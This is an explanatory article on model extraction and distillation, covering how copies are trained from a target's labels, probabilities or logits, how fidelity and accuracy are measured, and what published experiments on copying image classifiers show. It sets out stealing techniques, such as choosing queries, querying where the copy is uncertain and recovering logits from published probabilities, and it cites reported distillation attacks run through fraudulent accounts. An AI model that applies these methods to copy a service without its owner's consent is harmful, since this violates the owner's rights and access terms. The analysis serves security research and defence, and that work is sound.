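# How a target model's accuracy and the information in its outputs affect the quality of copies

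## What it means to copy a model, and how copies are measured

A trained machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a prompt, into an output, such as a class or text. Companies that own such models often keep the parameters, the numbers set by training, on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send inputs and receive outputs. Customers then have query access, also called black-box access, which means they can see the model's outputs but not how it computes them. Each output is an example of the model's behaviour, and anyone who gathers enough examples can train a second model to behave in much the same way. The original model is called the target, and the second model is called the copy. Security papers also call the target a victim and the copy a substitute, surrogate or thief.

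The quality of a copy depends in large part on obvious factors, such as the number of queries and the size of the network trained on the answers. It also depends on how often the target's answers are right and how much information each one contains. Increasing either often improves the copy. For instance, a target's accuracy can limit how closely a copy matches it. But more accurate targets sometimes produce worse copies, and explaining why requires a clear definition of "worse".

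### The loop

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes a two-step procedure for copying a model. The copier sends a set of images to the target and records its predictions, then trains a "knockoff" on the pairs of images and predictions. The knockoff can have a different architecture from the target. The paper found that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as 30 dollars.

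Before either step, the copier has to choose which inputs to send. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sort the options by their distance from the target's training data. The inputs may come from the same distribution, from a different collection about the same problem, from an unrelated problem, or from no real data at all. The chosen source is called the query distribution. The copier can also work in rounds, training a first copy on a few answers and then querying the inputs on which that copy is least certain. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, give two reasons to send few queries: each one may cost money, and sending many may give the copier away.

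Copying a model without its owner's permission is called extraction, or model stealing. Distillation is the same process used as an ordinary training method, and its literature calls the target a teacher and the copy a student. The clearest difference between the two is consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, but it also calls distillation a legitimate method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models.

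Extractors and distillers also differ in their access and aims. An extractor normally lacks the target's training set, as *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) stresses, while a distiller usually has it and can often inspect the teacher's internals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), authorised distillers may train a student on the teacher's inner activations, whereas adversarial ones often have only its outputs. *CaBaGe* (2024) contrasts the distiller, who wants good performance from a small model, with the extractor, who wants a close or accurate copy with few queries. Learning from a model's answers works the same way in both cases, so experiments on students that see only a finished teacher's outputs are also evidence about extraction.

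### What an answer can contain

Suppose a classifier with three classes looks at a photograph of a dog. The same computation can reach the customer in several forms, here from least to most revealing:

| Kind of answer | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Hard label | dog |
| Top two classes, with scores | dog 0.980, cat 0.018 |
| Soft label | dog 0.980, cat 0.018, car 0.002 |
| Logits | dog 6, cat 2, car 0 |

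A soft label gives a probability for every class. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes those probabilities. With three classes, the top two probabilities determine the third, but with a thousand classes they leave 998 unknown. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank outputs by detail in much the same way and expect a copier to do better with each increase in detail. The evidence so far supports this for labels and probabilities. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every paper that compared the two reported better copies from probabilities. Hard labels can still suffice if the copier can send more queries, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes.

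Logits add little information to precise probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the corresponding logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so the probabilities determine the logits up to that constant. Truong and colleagues found that the logits of the targets they examined averaged almost exactly zero, so they could recover the logits by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting the mean, with an error of around one part in a hundred thousand.

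Language models return different kinds of output. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and compute a probability for every possible next token before picking one. At a minimum, an API returns only the text. It may add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and perhaps of some alternatives. A model that reasons before it answers also writes a reasoning trace, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines as a sequence of intermediate steps followed by the final answer. Providers may show the whole trace or a summary, although the Frontier Model Forum reports that they typically obscure the full version.

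Log-probabilities reveal more about each token, while a trace supplies many more tokens. Which helps a copy more will depend on the task, so these four kinds of answer can't be strictly ranked.

### Accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy

Write $f(x)$ for the target's answer to input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the copy's answer, and $y$ for the true one. Out of $N$ test inputs, let $n[\cdot]$ be the number for which the statement in brackets holds. The three measures are then

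$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{n[\hat f(x)=y]}{N}$$

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{n[\hat f(x)=f(x)]}{N}$$

$$\text{joint accuracy}=\frac{n[\hat f(x)=f(x)=y]}{N}$$

A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, even when the target is wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues introduced joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models get right. Fidelity minus joint accuracy is therefore the share of inputs on which the copy repeats the target's mistake. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that fidelity is more practical for a copier to measure, because it requires only more of the target's answers and no true labels.

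Here are three invented copies, each tested on 100 inputs. A and B are copies of the same target, and C is a copy of a weaker target.

| | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 84 | 86 | 62 |
| Only the target right | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Only the copy right | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| **Target's accuracy** | 90% | 90% | 70% |
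| **Copy's accuracy** | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| **Fidelity** | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| **Joint accuracy** | 84% | 86% | 62% |
| **Copy's share of target's accuracy** | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

C is the least accurate copy, with 68 right answers. B is more accurate than A, and even more accurate than its own target, but A has higher fidelity because it reproduces five of the target's errors and B only two. When copies are ranked by the share of their target's accuracy that they attain, A comes last, since 86 out of 90 is a smaller fraction than C's 68 out of 70.

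"A worse copy" can mean lower accuracy, lower fidelity, or a lower share of the target's accuracy, and a change in the target can raise one while lowering another. Which measure matters depends on the copier's goal. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish theft, where someone wants a working model without paying for the API and so cares about accuracy, from reconnaissance, where an attacker studies the copy to find inputs that will fool the target and so needs the copy to reproduce the target's mistakes too. The share is mostly useful for comparing copies across tasks. Truong and colleagues report copies with 0.99 times the target's accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.92 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both targets were more than 95% accurate. If a target is inaccurate, a copy with a share near 1 is inaccurate too.

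Fidelity can be high without any copying, because two models that are usually right will usually agree even if neither was trained on the other's answers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, which are the 55% that the first gets right and the 5% that the third gets wrong. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, since their errors together cover at most 30%. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, although none of them is a copy. As a control, Stanton and colleagues train another student by the same procedure from an independent teacher and check whether it agrees with the original teacher just as often.

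Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier advantages including the target's architecture and training inputs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When the random elements of training differed from the target's, fidelity was about 93% on ordinary test images, 67% on images altered to cause mistakes, and 60% on random inputs. Matching those random elements too raised fidelity on ordinary images only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations of their own. A fidelity of 93% may therefore be close to the best that learning from answers can achieve on one task but a poor result on another.

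Comparing only language models' final answers ignores much of what they wrote. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) therefore measures agreement on final answers and, separately, the overlap between the student's and teacher's written reasoning, using BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences. BLEU is a crude proxy for similar reasoning, since the same argument can be written in quite different words.

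### The distillation loss and temperature

Training needs a loss, a number that says how far the copy's answer is from the target's and that the training procedure pushes down. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, supplied the standard one. It begins by turning logits $z_i$ into probabilities with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

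At $T=1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature spreads them more evenly. With $p$ for the target's probabilities and $q$ for the copy's, both at the same temperature, the loss on one input is the cross-entropy

$$L=-T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)$$

which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. Many papers write the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, instead. The two differ only by a term that depends on the target alone, so minimising either trains the same copy. The factor $T^2$ is there because high temperatures shrink the gradients, the signals that adjust the copy's parameters. When true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second, lightly weighted term that rewards the copy for predicting them.

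If the target returns only a hard label, $p$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, and at $T=1$ the loss is the negative log of the probability the copy assigns to that label. Copying a language model from text alone uses the same loss, with the target's whole text in place of the label.

Now take the dog again, with logits of 6, 2 and 0 for dog, cat and car:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
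| $T=1$ | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| $T=4$ | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

Both rows show that this dog looks more like a cat than a car, but at temperature 1 that barely affects the loss. A copy that answers 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is right about the dog but gives cat and car the same probability. Its KL divergence from the target is 0.0067 at temperature 1. At temperature 4, including the factor of 16, it is 0.19, about 28 times as large. The higher temperature gives the small probabilities more weight in the loss, though it adds no information that the precise probabilities lacked.

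The copier can compute the softened values without the owner's help by raising each published probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

Hinton calls the information in those small probabilities "dark knowledge". In the 2015 paper's example, a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers show how the model groups things, and so how it will treat new inputs. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs at temperature 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for the transfer, so the copy could learn about 3s only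 from the target's probabilities on other digits. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one parameter, a bias that made it answer "3" too rarely.

### How much an answer tells the copy

A hard label from a model with $N$ classes carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. This maximum applies when the copy has no information about what the label will be, and the average falls as the copy learns. If a copy correctly gives one class a 90% chance and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine, the label carries about 0.79 bits on average, and if it correctly gives one class a 100% chance, the label carries no information. The information in a label therefore depends on both the target and the copy, so the same label can be informative for one copy and redundant for another. This is also why it helps to send queries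 where the copy is uncertain.

A soft label over ten classes can constrain the copy much more than a hard label, because it contains nine independent numbers (the tenth follows from the rest). *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, describes a speech recognition model trained on only 3% of the usual data. With hard labels alone, its accuracy at classifying short stretches of sound peaked at 44.5%. When it also had soft labels from a model that scored 58.9%, it reached 57.0%.

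Nine numbers help only if they differ from what the label already implied. Doubling the logits in the dog example to 12, 4 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.99966, 0.00034 and 0.000006. At full precision no information is lost, and a temperature of 8 recovers the 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 in the table above. But an API that rounds to three decimals will return 1.000, 0.000 and 0.000, which contains no more information than a hard label. Orekondy and colleagues discuss such rounding as a defence. Even without rounding, a copier who trains at temperature 1 will learn little from these probabilities beyond the label "dog". *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) concludes that when a teacher's performance and confidence are both too high, its soft labels begin to look like hard ones, and the reason for using them disappears.

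## Three image classifiers that return only labels

When a target returns only labels, the copier learns nothing directly about its confidence. The copy's quality depends heavily on how often the labels are right and on which inputs they describe. Oliynyk and colleagues varied both in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. SimpleNet, a compact network with about 5 million parameters, classified 91.76% of the test images correctly. The other two targets used ResNet-34, a larger architecture with about 21 million parameters. One was trained from scratch, starting with random parameters, and reached 93.61%. The other was pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, before training on CIFAR-10, and reached 97.14%.

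Oliynyk and colleagues then trained 180 copies of each target. The copies used SimpleNet, ResNet-34 or the smaller ResNet-18, and each learned from 1,000 to 45,000 labels. The researchers trained the SimpleNet copies from scratch but used ImageNet pre-training for the ResNet copies. The queries came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10 (a harder collection with the same ten classes) or from an image generator. All the copies were tested on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

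### Right answers are easier to copy than mistakes

In the easiest setting for the copier, the queries were 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the copy had the target's architecture. Fidelity then rose with the target's accuracy:

| | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy | 91.76% | 93.61% | 97.14% |
| Copy's accuracy | 90.27% | 96.67% | 96.49% |
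| **Fidelity** | 90.61% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
| Share of target's right answers reproduced | 94.83% | 98.44% | 98.18% |
| Share of target's mistakes reproduced | 43.57% | 21.13% | 51.40% |

The order was the same at all four smaller query budgets. Oliynyk and colleagues explain it using the last two rows. The copies reproduced 95 to 98% of the target's right answers but only 21 to 51% of its mistakes, so a target that makes fewer mistakes has less behaviour that is hard to copy. This makes sense because a right answer usually fits a pattern that thousands of other labels also illustrate. A mistake often depends on quirks of one network and randomness in its training, so labels for other images are little help in predicting it.

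Let $a$ be the target's accuracy, $p$ the share of its right answers that the copy reproduces, and $q$ the share of its mistakes that the copy reproduces. Then

$$\text{fidelity}=p\,a+q\,(1-a)$$

For SimpleNet, 0.9483 × 0.9176 + 0.4357 × 0.0824 = 0.9061, which must equal the measured fidelity because $p$ and $q$ come from the same counts. The equation can predict fidelity for other targets only if $p$ and $q$ stay roughly constant from one target to the next. Each extra point of target accuracy then adds $p-q$ points of fidelity, about half a point with SimpleNet's values.

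The values of $p$ and $q$ vary in the table above, where the copy's architecture changes along with the target's. But Oliynyk and colleagues also tried every copy architecture against every target. With a ResNet-34 copy, $p$ barely changed across the three targets (98.5%, 98.4% and 98.2%). With the values for the SimpleNet target ($p$ = 98.5%, $q$ = 19.4%), the equation predicts that raising the target's accuracy by 5.38 points will raise fidelity by 4.25 points. Measured fidelity rose by 4.89 points, from 91.95% to 96.84%. The explanation therefore accounts for most of the effect when a strong copy learns from the target's own training images.

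### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

Stanton and colleagues' example of three independently trained models showed that two models' accuracies alone limit how often they can agree. The same reasoning works for any pair. If $b$ is the copy's accuracy, both models are right on at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs, even when their mistakes never overlap. They disagree on at least $|a-b|$, because exactly one of them is right there. Hence

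$$a+b-1\;\le\;\text{fidelity}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

The lower limit is a case of the Fréchet bounds, a classical result on how much two events can overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies these bounds to the errors of pairs of language models.

Given the accuracies of the pre-trained target and its copy, the copy's fidelity must lie between 93.63% and 99.35%. Any model as accurate as that copy would agree with the target on at least 93.63% of the test images, even if it was trained without any of the target's labels. For SimpleNet and its copy the range is wider, from 82.03% to 98.51%. A fidelity of 93% would therefore be a good result for SimpleNet's copy, but it is below the minimum possible for the pre-trained target's copy.

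To correct for this, researchers who compare classifiers use error consistency, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines. They take the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtract the share expected if the models' mistakes were independent, and divide the result by 1 minus that expected share. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same inputs.

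The error consistency calculated from Oliynyk and colleagues' figures is 0.51 for SimpleNet and its copy, 0.36 for the from-scratch ResNet-34 and its copy, and 0.53 for the pre-trained pair. The from-scratch pair's value is low partly because the copy was three points more accurate than its target, which limits error consistency to at most 0.67. From the least to the most accurate target, fidelity rose by more than six points, but error consistency rose by only 0.02. Nearly all the extra agreement arose because both models were right more often. There is little sign that the copy of the most accurate target had learned more of its target's peculiarities.

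### Does the target's accuracy cap fidelity?

Oliynyk and colleagues describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity. Fidelity stayed below the target's accuracy in all 15 of their tests with original data and matching architectures.

This isn't logically necessary. An exact duplicate of a target that is right 70% of the time has a fidelity of 100%. By the equation above, fidelity exceeds $a$ whenever $q(1-a) > (1-p)a$, which means that the target's mistakes that the copy reproduces outnumber the target's right answers that it misses.

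In some of the paper's own results, a copy's fidelity exceeded the target's accuracy. The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet had a fidelity of 91.95% to a target that was 91.76% accurate, because it reproduced 160 of the target's mistakes and missed 141 of its right answers. That margin of 19 images in 10,000 would alone be weak evidence of a general pattern. However, Oliynyk and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 copies on synthetic images and tested them on 5,000 others. Fidelity exceeded the target's accuracy in 12 of those 15 cases, by up to 2.3 points.

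*On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models* (Pape, Däubener and colleagues, 2023) reports larger margins. Pape and colleagues copied three targets on each of two datasets from labels alone. Oliynyk and colleagues cite the results as support for their view because fidelity rose with the target's accuracy. But when the copy was a pre-trained ResNet-152, fidelity was higher than the target's accuracy in all six cases. Fidelity was 85.18% for a CIFAR-10 target with 83.6% accuracy, and 91.06% for a target with 88.5% accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Pape and colleagues measured accuracy on one half of each test set and fidelity on the other, so the smallest margins (0.02 points in one case) are not meaningful. The 2.56-point gap on SVHN is too large to be chance, unless one half was noticeably easier.

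The target's accuracy looks like a cap on fidelity because a very accurate copy must have a fidelity close to it. When the copy is more accurate than the target, fidelity lies between $a-(1-b)$ and $a+(1-b)$, so it can't differ from the target's accuracy by more than the copy's error rate. A copy that was always right would have a fidelity of exactly $a$. The ResNet-34 copies of the two weaker targets were wrong on less than 4% of the test images, so their fidelity had to be close to the target's accuracy. The same would be true of any model that accurate.

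### How a copy became more accurate than its target

The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet classified 96.29% of the test images correctly, 4.53 points more than the target that had supplied its labels. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Test images |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,035 |
| Only the target right | 141 |
| Only the copy right | 594 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 160 |
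| Both wrong, different answers | 70 |

The copy got 594 of the target's 824 mistakes right, at the cost of 141 images on which only the target was right.

The most likely explanation is that SimpleNet made few mistakes on the queries because it had trained on those images. A network usually labels its training images far more accurately than new ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *SecurityNet* that all the targets in one earlier study of such attacks had 100% accuracy on their training images. Oliynyk and colleagues do not report this figure for SimpleNet, but if it was close to 100%, the copier received almost entirely correct CIFAR-10 labels, with few of the mistakes that SimpleNet makes on new images.

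The accuracy of the other copies supports this. With 45,000 original images, the ResNet-34 copies of the three targets scored 96.29%, 96.67% and 96.49%, and the ResNet-18 copies scored 95.28%, 95.29% and 95.39%. A more accurate target raised the copy's fidelity but barely changed its accuracy. With CINIC-10 queries, most of which were new to the targets, the target's accuracy clearly affected the copy's accuracy, and the ResNet-34 copies scored 88.73%, 90.15% and 93.28%.

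The copy reached 96.29%, while SimpleNet reached only 91.76% after learning from the correct labels, so good labels alone don't explain the copy's result. The copy was also a larger network, and its pre-training had already taught it visual features that SimpleNet had to learn from CIFAR-10.

A pre-trained copy can outperform its target even when many of the labels are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled ImageNet's validation images, and a student learned from those labels. The student was a simple classifier trained on features from DINO, a network that had already learned from images without class labels. Its accuracy was about halfway between AlexNet's and what it could achieve with correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher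 with 70% and end up at 75%. It suggests that the two models have learned different things, and that training can combine them.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a related result for classifiers that output probabilities. Write $g$ for the true probabilities, $f_w$ for the weak teacher's and $f_s$ for the trained student's. Then, averaged over inputs,

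$$\text{loss}(g,f_s)\;\le\;\text{loss}(g,f_w)-\text{KL}(f_s\,\|\,f_w)$$

where the loss is cross-entropy. The student beats the teacher by at least as much as it still diverges from the teacher after training. The proof assumes that the student could represent the truth exactly, that mixtures of possible students are also possible students, and that training minimises this particular KL divergence, which has the student's probabilities first and so reverses the usual order. Real copying rarely meets all these conditions, and the theorem concerns loss, which can fall without any change in accuracy.

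A copy that is 4.53 points more accurate than its target must give a different label on at least 4.53% of inputs, so its fidelity, measured by matching labels, can be at most 95.47%. Such a copy suits theft but not reconnaissance, for which it would have to reproduce the target's mistakes.

### Synthetic queries reverse the order

A copier may have no suitable photographs. For this case, Oliynyk and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text into pictures. They used short prompts, such as "cat photo" or "green frog photo", and a list of defects to avoid. Prompts that asked only for a bird produced birds of similar size and colour, so the researchers named about thirty kinds, from ostrich to nuthatch. The generated pictures show recognisable objects, unlike the random noise that other copiers have used.

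This table gives fidelity on the real CIFAR-10 test images after 45,000 queries of each type:

| Queries | Copy | SimpleNet target (91.76%) | ResNet-34 target, from scratch (93.61%) | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained (97.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| | ResNet-18 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| | ResNet-34 | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 86.38% | 85.98% | 81.73% |
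| | ResNet-18 | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| | ResNet-34 | 88.49% | 90.26% | 93.25% |
| Synthetic | SimpleNet | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| | ResNet-18 | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |
| | ResNet-34 | 80.88% | 77.44% | 76.38% |

With synthetic queries, the most accurate target gave the worst copy for all three architectures. The effect was largest for SimpleNet copies. Their fidelity fell from 68.35% with the weakest target to 51.01% with the most accurate one, and their accuracy fell from 67.10% to 50.99%.

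In the equation for fidelity, the loss came from $p$. SimpleNet copies reproduced 70.7% of the SimpleNet target's right answers, but only 51.7% of the pre-trained ResNet-34's. ResNet-18 copies reproduced 82.5% and 75.1%, respectively. The pre-trained ResNet-34 was the most accurate target, so it had more right answers to copy, but with synthetic queries $p$ fell by far more than its extra accuracy could make up for.

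Oliynyk and colleagues argue that SimpleNet copies, which were trained from scratch, learn better from a target that was also trained from scratch. This fits all the SimpleNet results. The pre-trained target gave the lowest fidelity with every type of query, by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10, 4.25 on CINIC-10 and 17.33 on synthetic images. But the explanation doesn't fit the ResNet copies, which had ImageNet pre-training like the most accurate target and so should have learned well from it. Their results still reversed with synthetic queries. Oliynyk and colleagues call the ResNet-18 result surprising and don't explain it.

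The ResNet-18 reversal is also less regular than the SimpleNet one. The pre-trained target gave the highest fidelity with 1,000 or 5,000 synthetic queries and fell behind only from 10,000. Fidelity to this target dropped from 72.14% with 5,000 queries to 69.16% with 20,000, although more labels should help. The paper gives one figure per configuration and no spread, so some differences of two or three points may be noise. When the researchers selected or altered the synthetic queries to make them more useful, the pre-trained target gave the worst ResNet-18 copy in five of the eight tests with at least 10,000 queries, including both tests with 45,000.

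The copies learned how the targets classify synthetic images. On the 5,000 held-back synthetic images, the ResNet-18 copies had the usual order, with fidelities of 90.80%, 92.94% and 97.50%. This agreement didn't carry over to real photographs, and it carried over least for the copy that scored 97.50%. A copier who could test only on synthetic images would therefore have chosen the wrong copy.

One possible reason is that the most accurate target's labels added too little to what the copier already knew. Someone who generates a picture from the prompt "cat photo" can guess that the label will be "cat". On the held-back synthetic images, the label matched the prompt 88.46% and 91.40% of the time for the two weaker targets and 96.78% for the most accurate one. By the same calculation as for hard labels in general, each label gives someone who knows the prompt at most 0.88, 0.70 and 0.31 bits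 of information, respectively. The weaker targets' labels differed from the prompts more often, and those differences may have helped train the copy to match the target's boundaries between classes.

This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why copies of the best target were also less accurate on real images. A useful test would be to train a copy using the classes named in the prompts as labels, without querying any target. If that copy agreed with the best target on about 74% of real photographs, the 45,000 labels from that target would have contributed almost nothing.

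### Accuracy or shared pre-training?

Three targets are too few to isolate the effect of accuracy. The most accurate target was also the only one with pre-training, and the least accurate was the smallest and had a different architecture from the other two. Oliynyk and colleagues cite the two ResNet-34 targets as evidence that accuracy matters more than complexity. But those two also differ in pre-training, so a pre-trained copy might agree more with the more accurate one because that target and the copy began with similar features.

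A much larger sample gave the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues copied 389 publicly available image classifiers, mostly by training ResNet-18 models on half of each target's training images. More accurate targets tended to have less accurate copies, with correlations of −0.693 on CIFAR-10, −0.844 on ImageNet and −0.873 on CIFAR-100. Across the whole sample, a copy's agreement with its target correlated almost perfectly with the copy's accuracy.

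These targets returned full probabilities, so the experiment isn't a direct test of copying from labels. The copies were also weak, averaging about 80% of their targets' accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they apparently had no pre-training. In that respect they resemble the SimpleNet copies, which did worst against the pre-trained target with every type of query. A more accurate target may help only a copier whose own model is good enough to imitate it. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of +0.998 for a group of poorly performing CIFAR-10 targets, so the direction of the correlation can also depend on the range of targets.

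In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) studied a copier with a very strong model. Their main copy was ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 303 million parameters, pre-trained on a version of ImageNet with 14 million images. It learned from the target's labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a budget of only 5,000 queries. Four of the seven targets were ResNets pre-trained on the smaller, standard version of ImageNet, and the other three were vision transformers pre-trained on the larger version. In the main experiment, Raj and Varma trained only the final layer of each target and of the copy, leaving the pre-trained features unchanged. Caltech-256 is a set of photographs of objects in 256 classes.

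| Target | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 fidelity | Caltech-256 accuracy | Caltech-256 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 67.75% | 46.23% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 77.85% | 74.36% | 52.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 71.56% | 58.47% | 44.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64% | 75.39% | 74.78% | 56.75% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 84.78% | 54.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 87.67% | 54.72% |
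| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.28% | 94.13% | 62.94% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy and fidelity are strongly related, with one exception among the ResNets. The relationship is weaker on Caltech-256, where the copy agreed more with ResNet-101 than with ViT-B/16, although ViT-B/16 was almost 13 points more accurate.

Shared pre-training could produce much of this pattern. When the target and the copy are both ViT-L/16 and only their final layers have changed, they are nearly the same network, so the copier only has to recover the layer that turns their shared features into classes. For a ResNet-18 target, the copier has to imitate decisions based on quite different features. Raj and Varma propose shared pre-training as the reason vision transformers are easier to steal. They add that the transformers' features already separate the CIFAR-10 classes well, which leaves little for the final layer to do.

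Further results in the paper's supplement suggest that accuracy isn't the only factor. Each copy began from the same pre-trained model as its target, and one target used a transformer from CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions. On Caltech-256, the CLIP-based target was 91.98% accurate and its copy reached 71.39% fidelity. ViT-L/16 was 94.13% accurate, but its copy reached only 60.95% fidelity. On Indoor-67, a set of photographs of interiors, the CLIP-based target was again less accurate, but its copy's fidelity was 11 points higher. Since every copy shared its target's pre-training, the type of pre-training seems to matter as well as whether the two models share it.

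The best evidence that accuracy has an effect of its own is a comparison of two of Raj and Varma's experiments. They trained six of the seven targets a second time, adjusting all the layers, and again used a ViT-L/16 as the copy. Each of these six architectures therefore appears twice, with the same pre-training but different accuracy. Full training made the target more accurate in all 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, and fidelity rose in 16 of them. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 80.74% to 96.54% and fidelity from 73.20% to 90.89%. Adjusting every layer also moves a target away from its pre-trained features, so shared features can't easily explain the increase in fidelity.

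But the size of the effect varied greatly. On Indoor-67, the same change made ResNet-18 almost 21 points more accurate but raised its copy's fidelity by only one point. On Caltech-256, ResNet-18 gained nine points of accuracy, while its copy lost almost two points of fidelity. Once all the CIFAR-10 targets were between 96.5% and 98.5% accurate, ranking them by accuracy no longer predicted how well each was copied. ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 were both 98.33% accurate, but the copy of ViT-S/16 agreed with its target on 94.01% of images and the copy of ViT-B/16 on 91.06%.

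It is hard to tell from earlier studies how much of the remaining variation is due to pre-training. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Only seven reported whether the target was trained from scratch or from pre-trained parameters, and 18 reported this for the copy.

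## Image classifiers queried with random noise

A copier who has neither photographs nor an image generator can still send a target random pixels. Random pixels have no correct label, so the target's accuracy on real images can affect the copy only indirectly, through how the target responds to inputs unlike its training data. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures and queried them with white noise. They concluded that extraction gets worse as the target becomes more accurate, the same reversal that Oliynyk and colleagues saw with synthetic images.

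The three targets returned soft labels. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of about 100,000 parameters in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The other two were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters: LeNet, with about 400,000 parameters, and a resized AlexNet, with about 4 million. Zhang and colleagues copied each target with all three architectures and used no pre-training. The table gives each copy's accuracy on real pictures of clothing, where guessing would score 10%:

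| Target | Target's accuracy | MLP copy | LeNet copy | AlexNet copy | Mean of the three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 88.0% | 40.9% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| LeNet | 90.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 25.1% | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 91.1% | 11.5% | 15.8% | 23.7% | 17.0% |

### Forty times the size, three points more accurate

Only the MLP copy got steadily worse as the target's accuracy rose. The LeNet copy scored highest with the target of middle accuracy, and the AlexNet copy scored about the same with all three targets. The copies' mean score rose and then fell as target accuracy increased, and the best of the nine copies came from a target only 0.4 points less accurate than the most accurate one.

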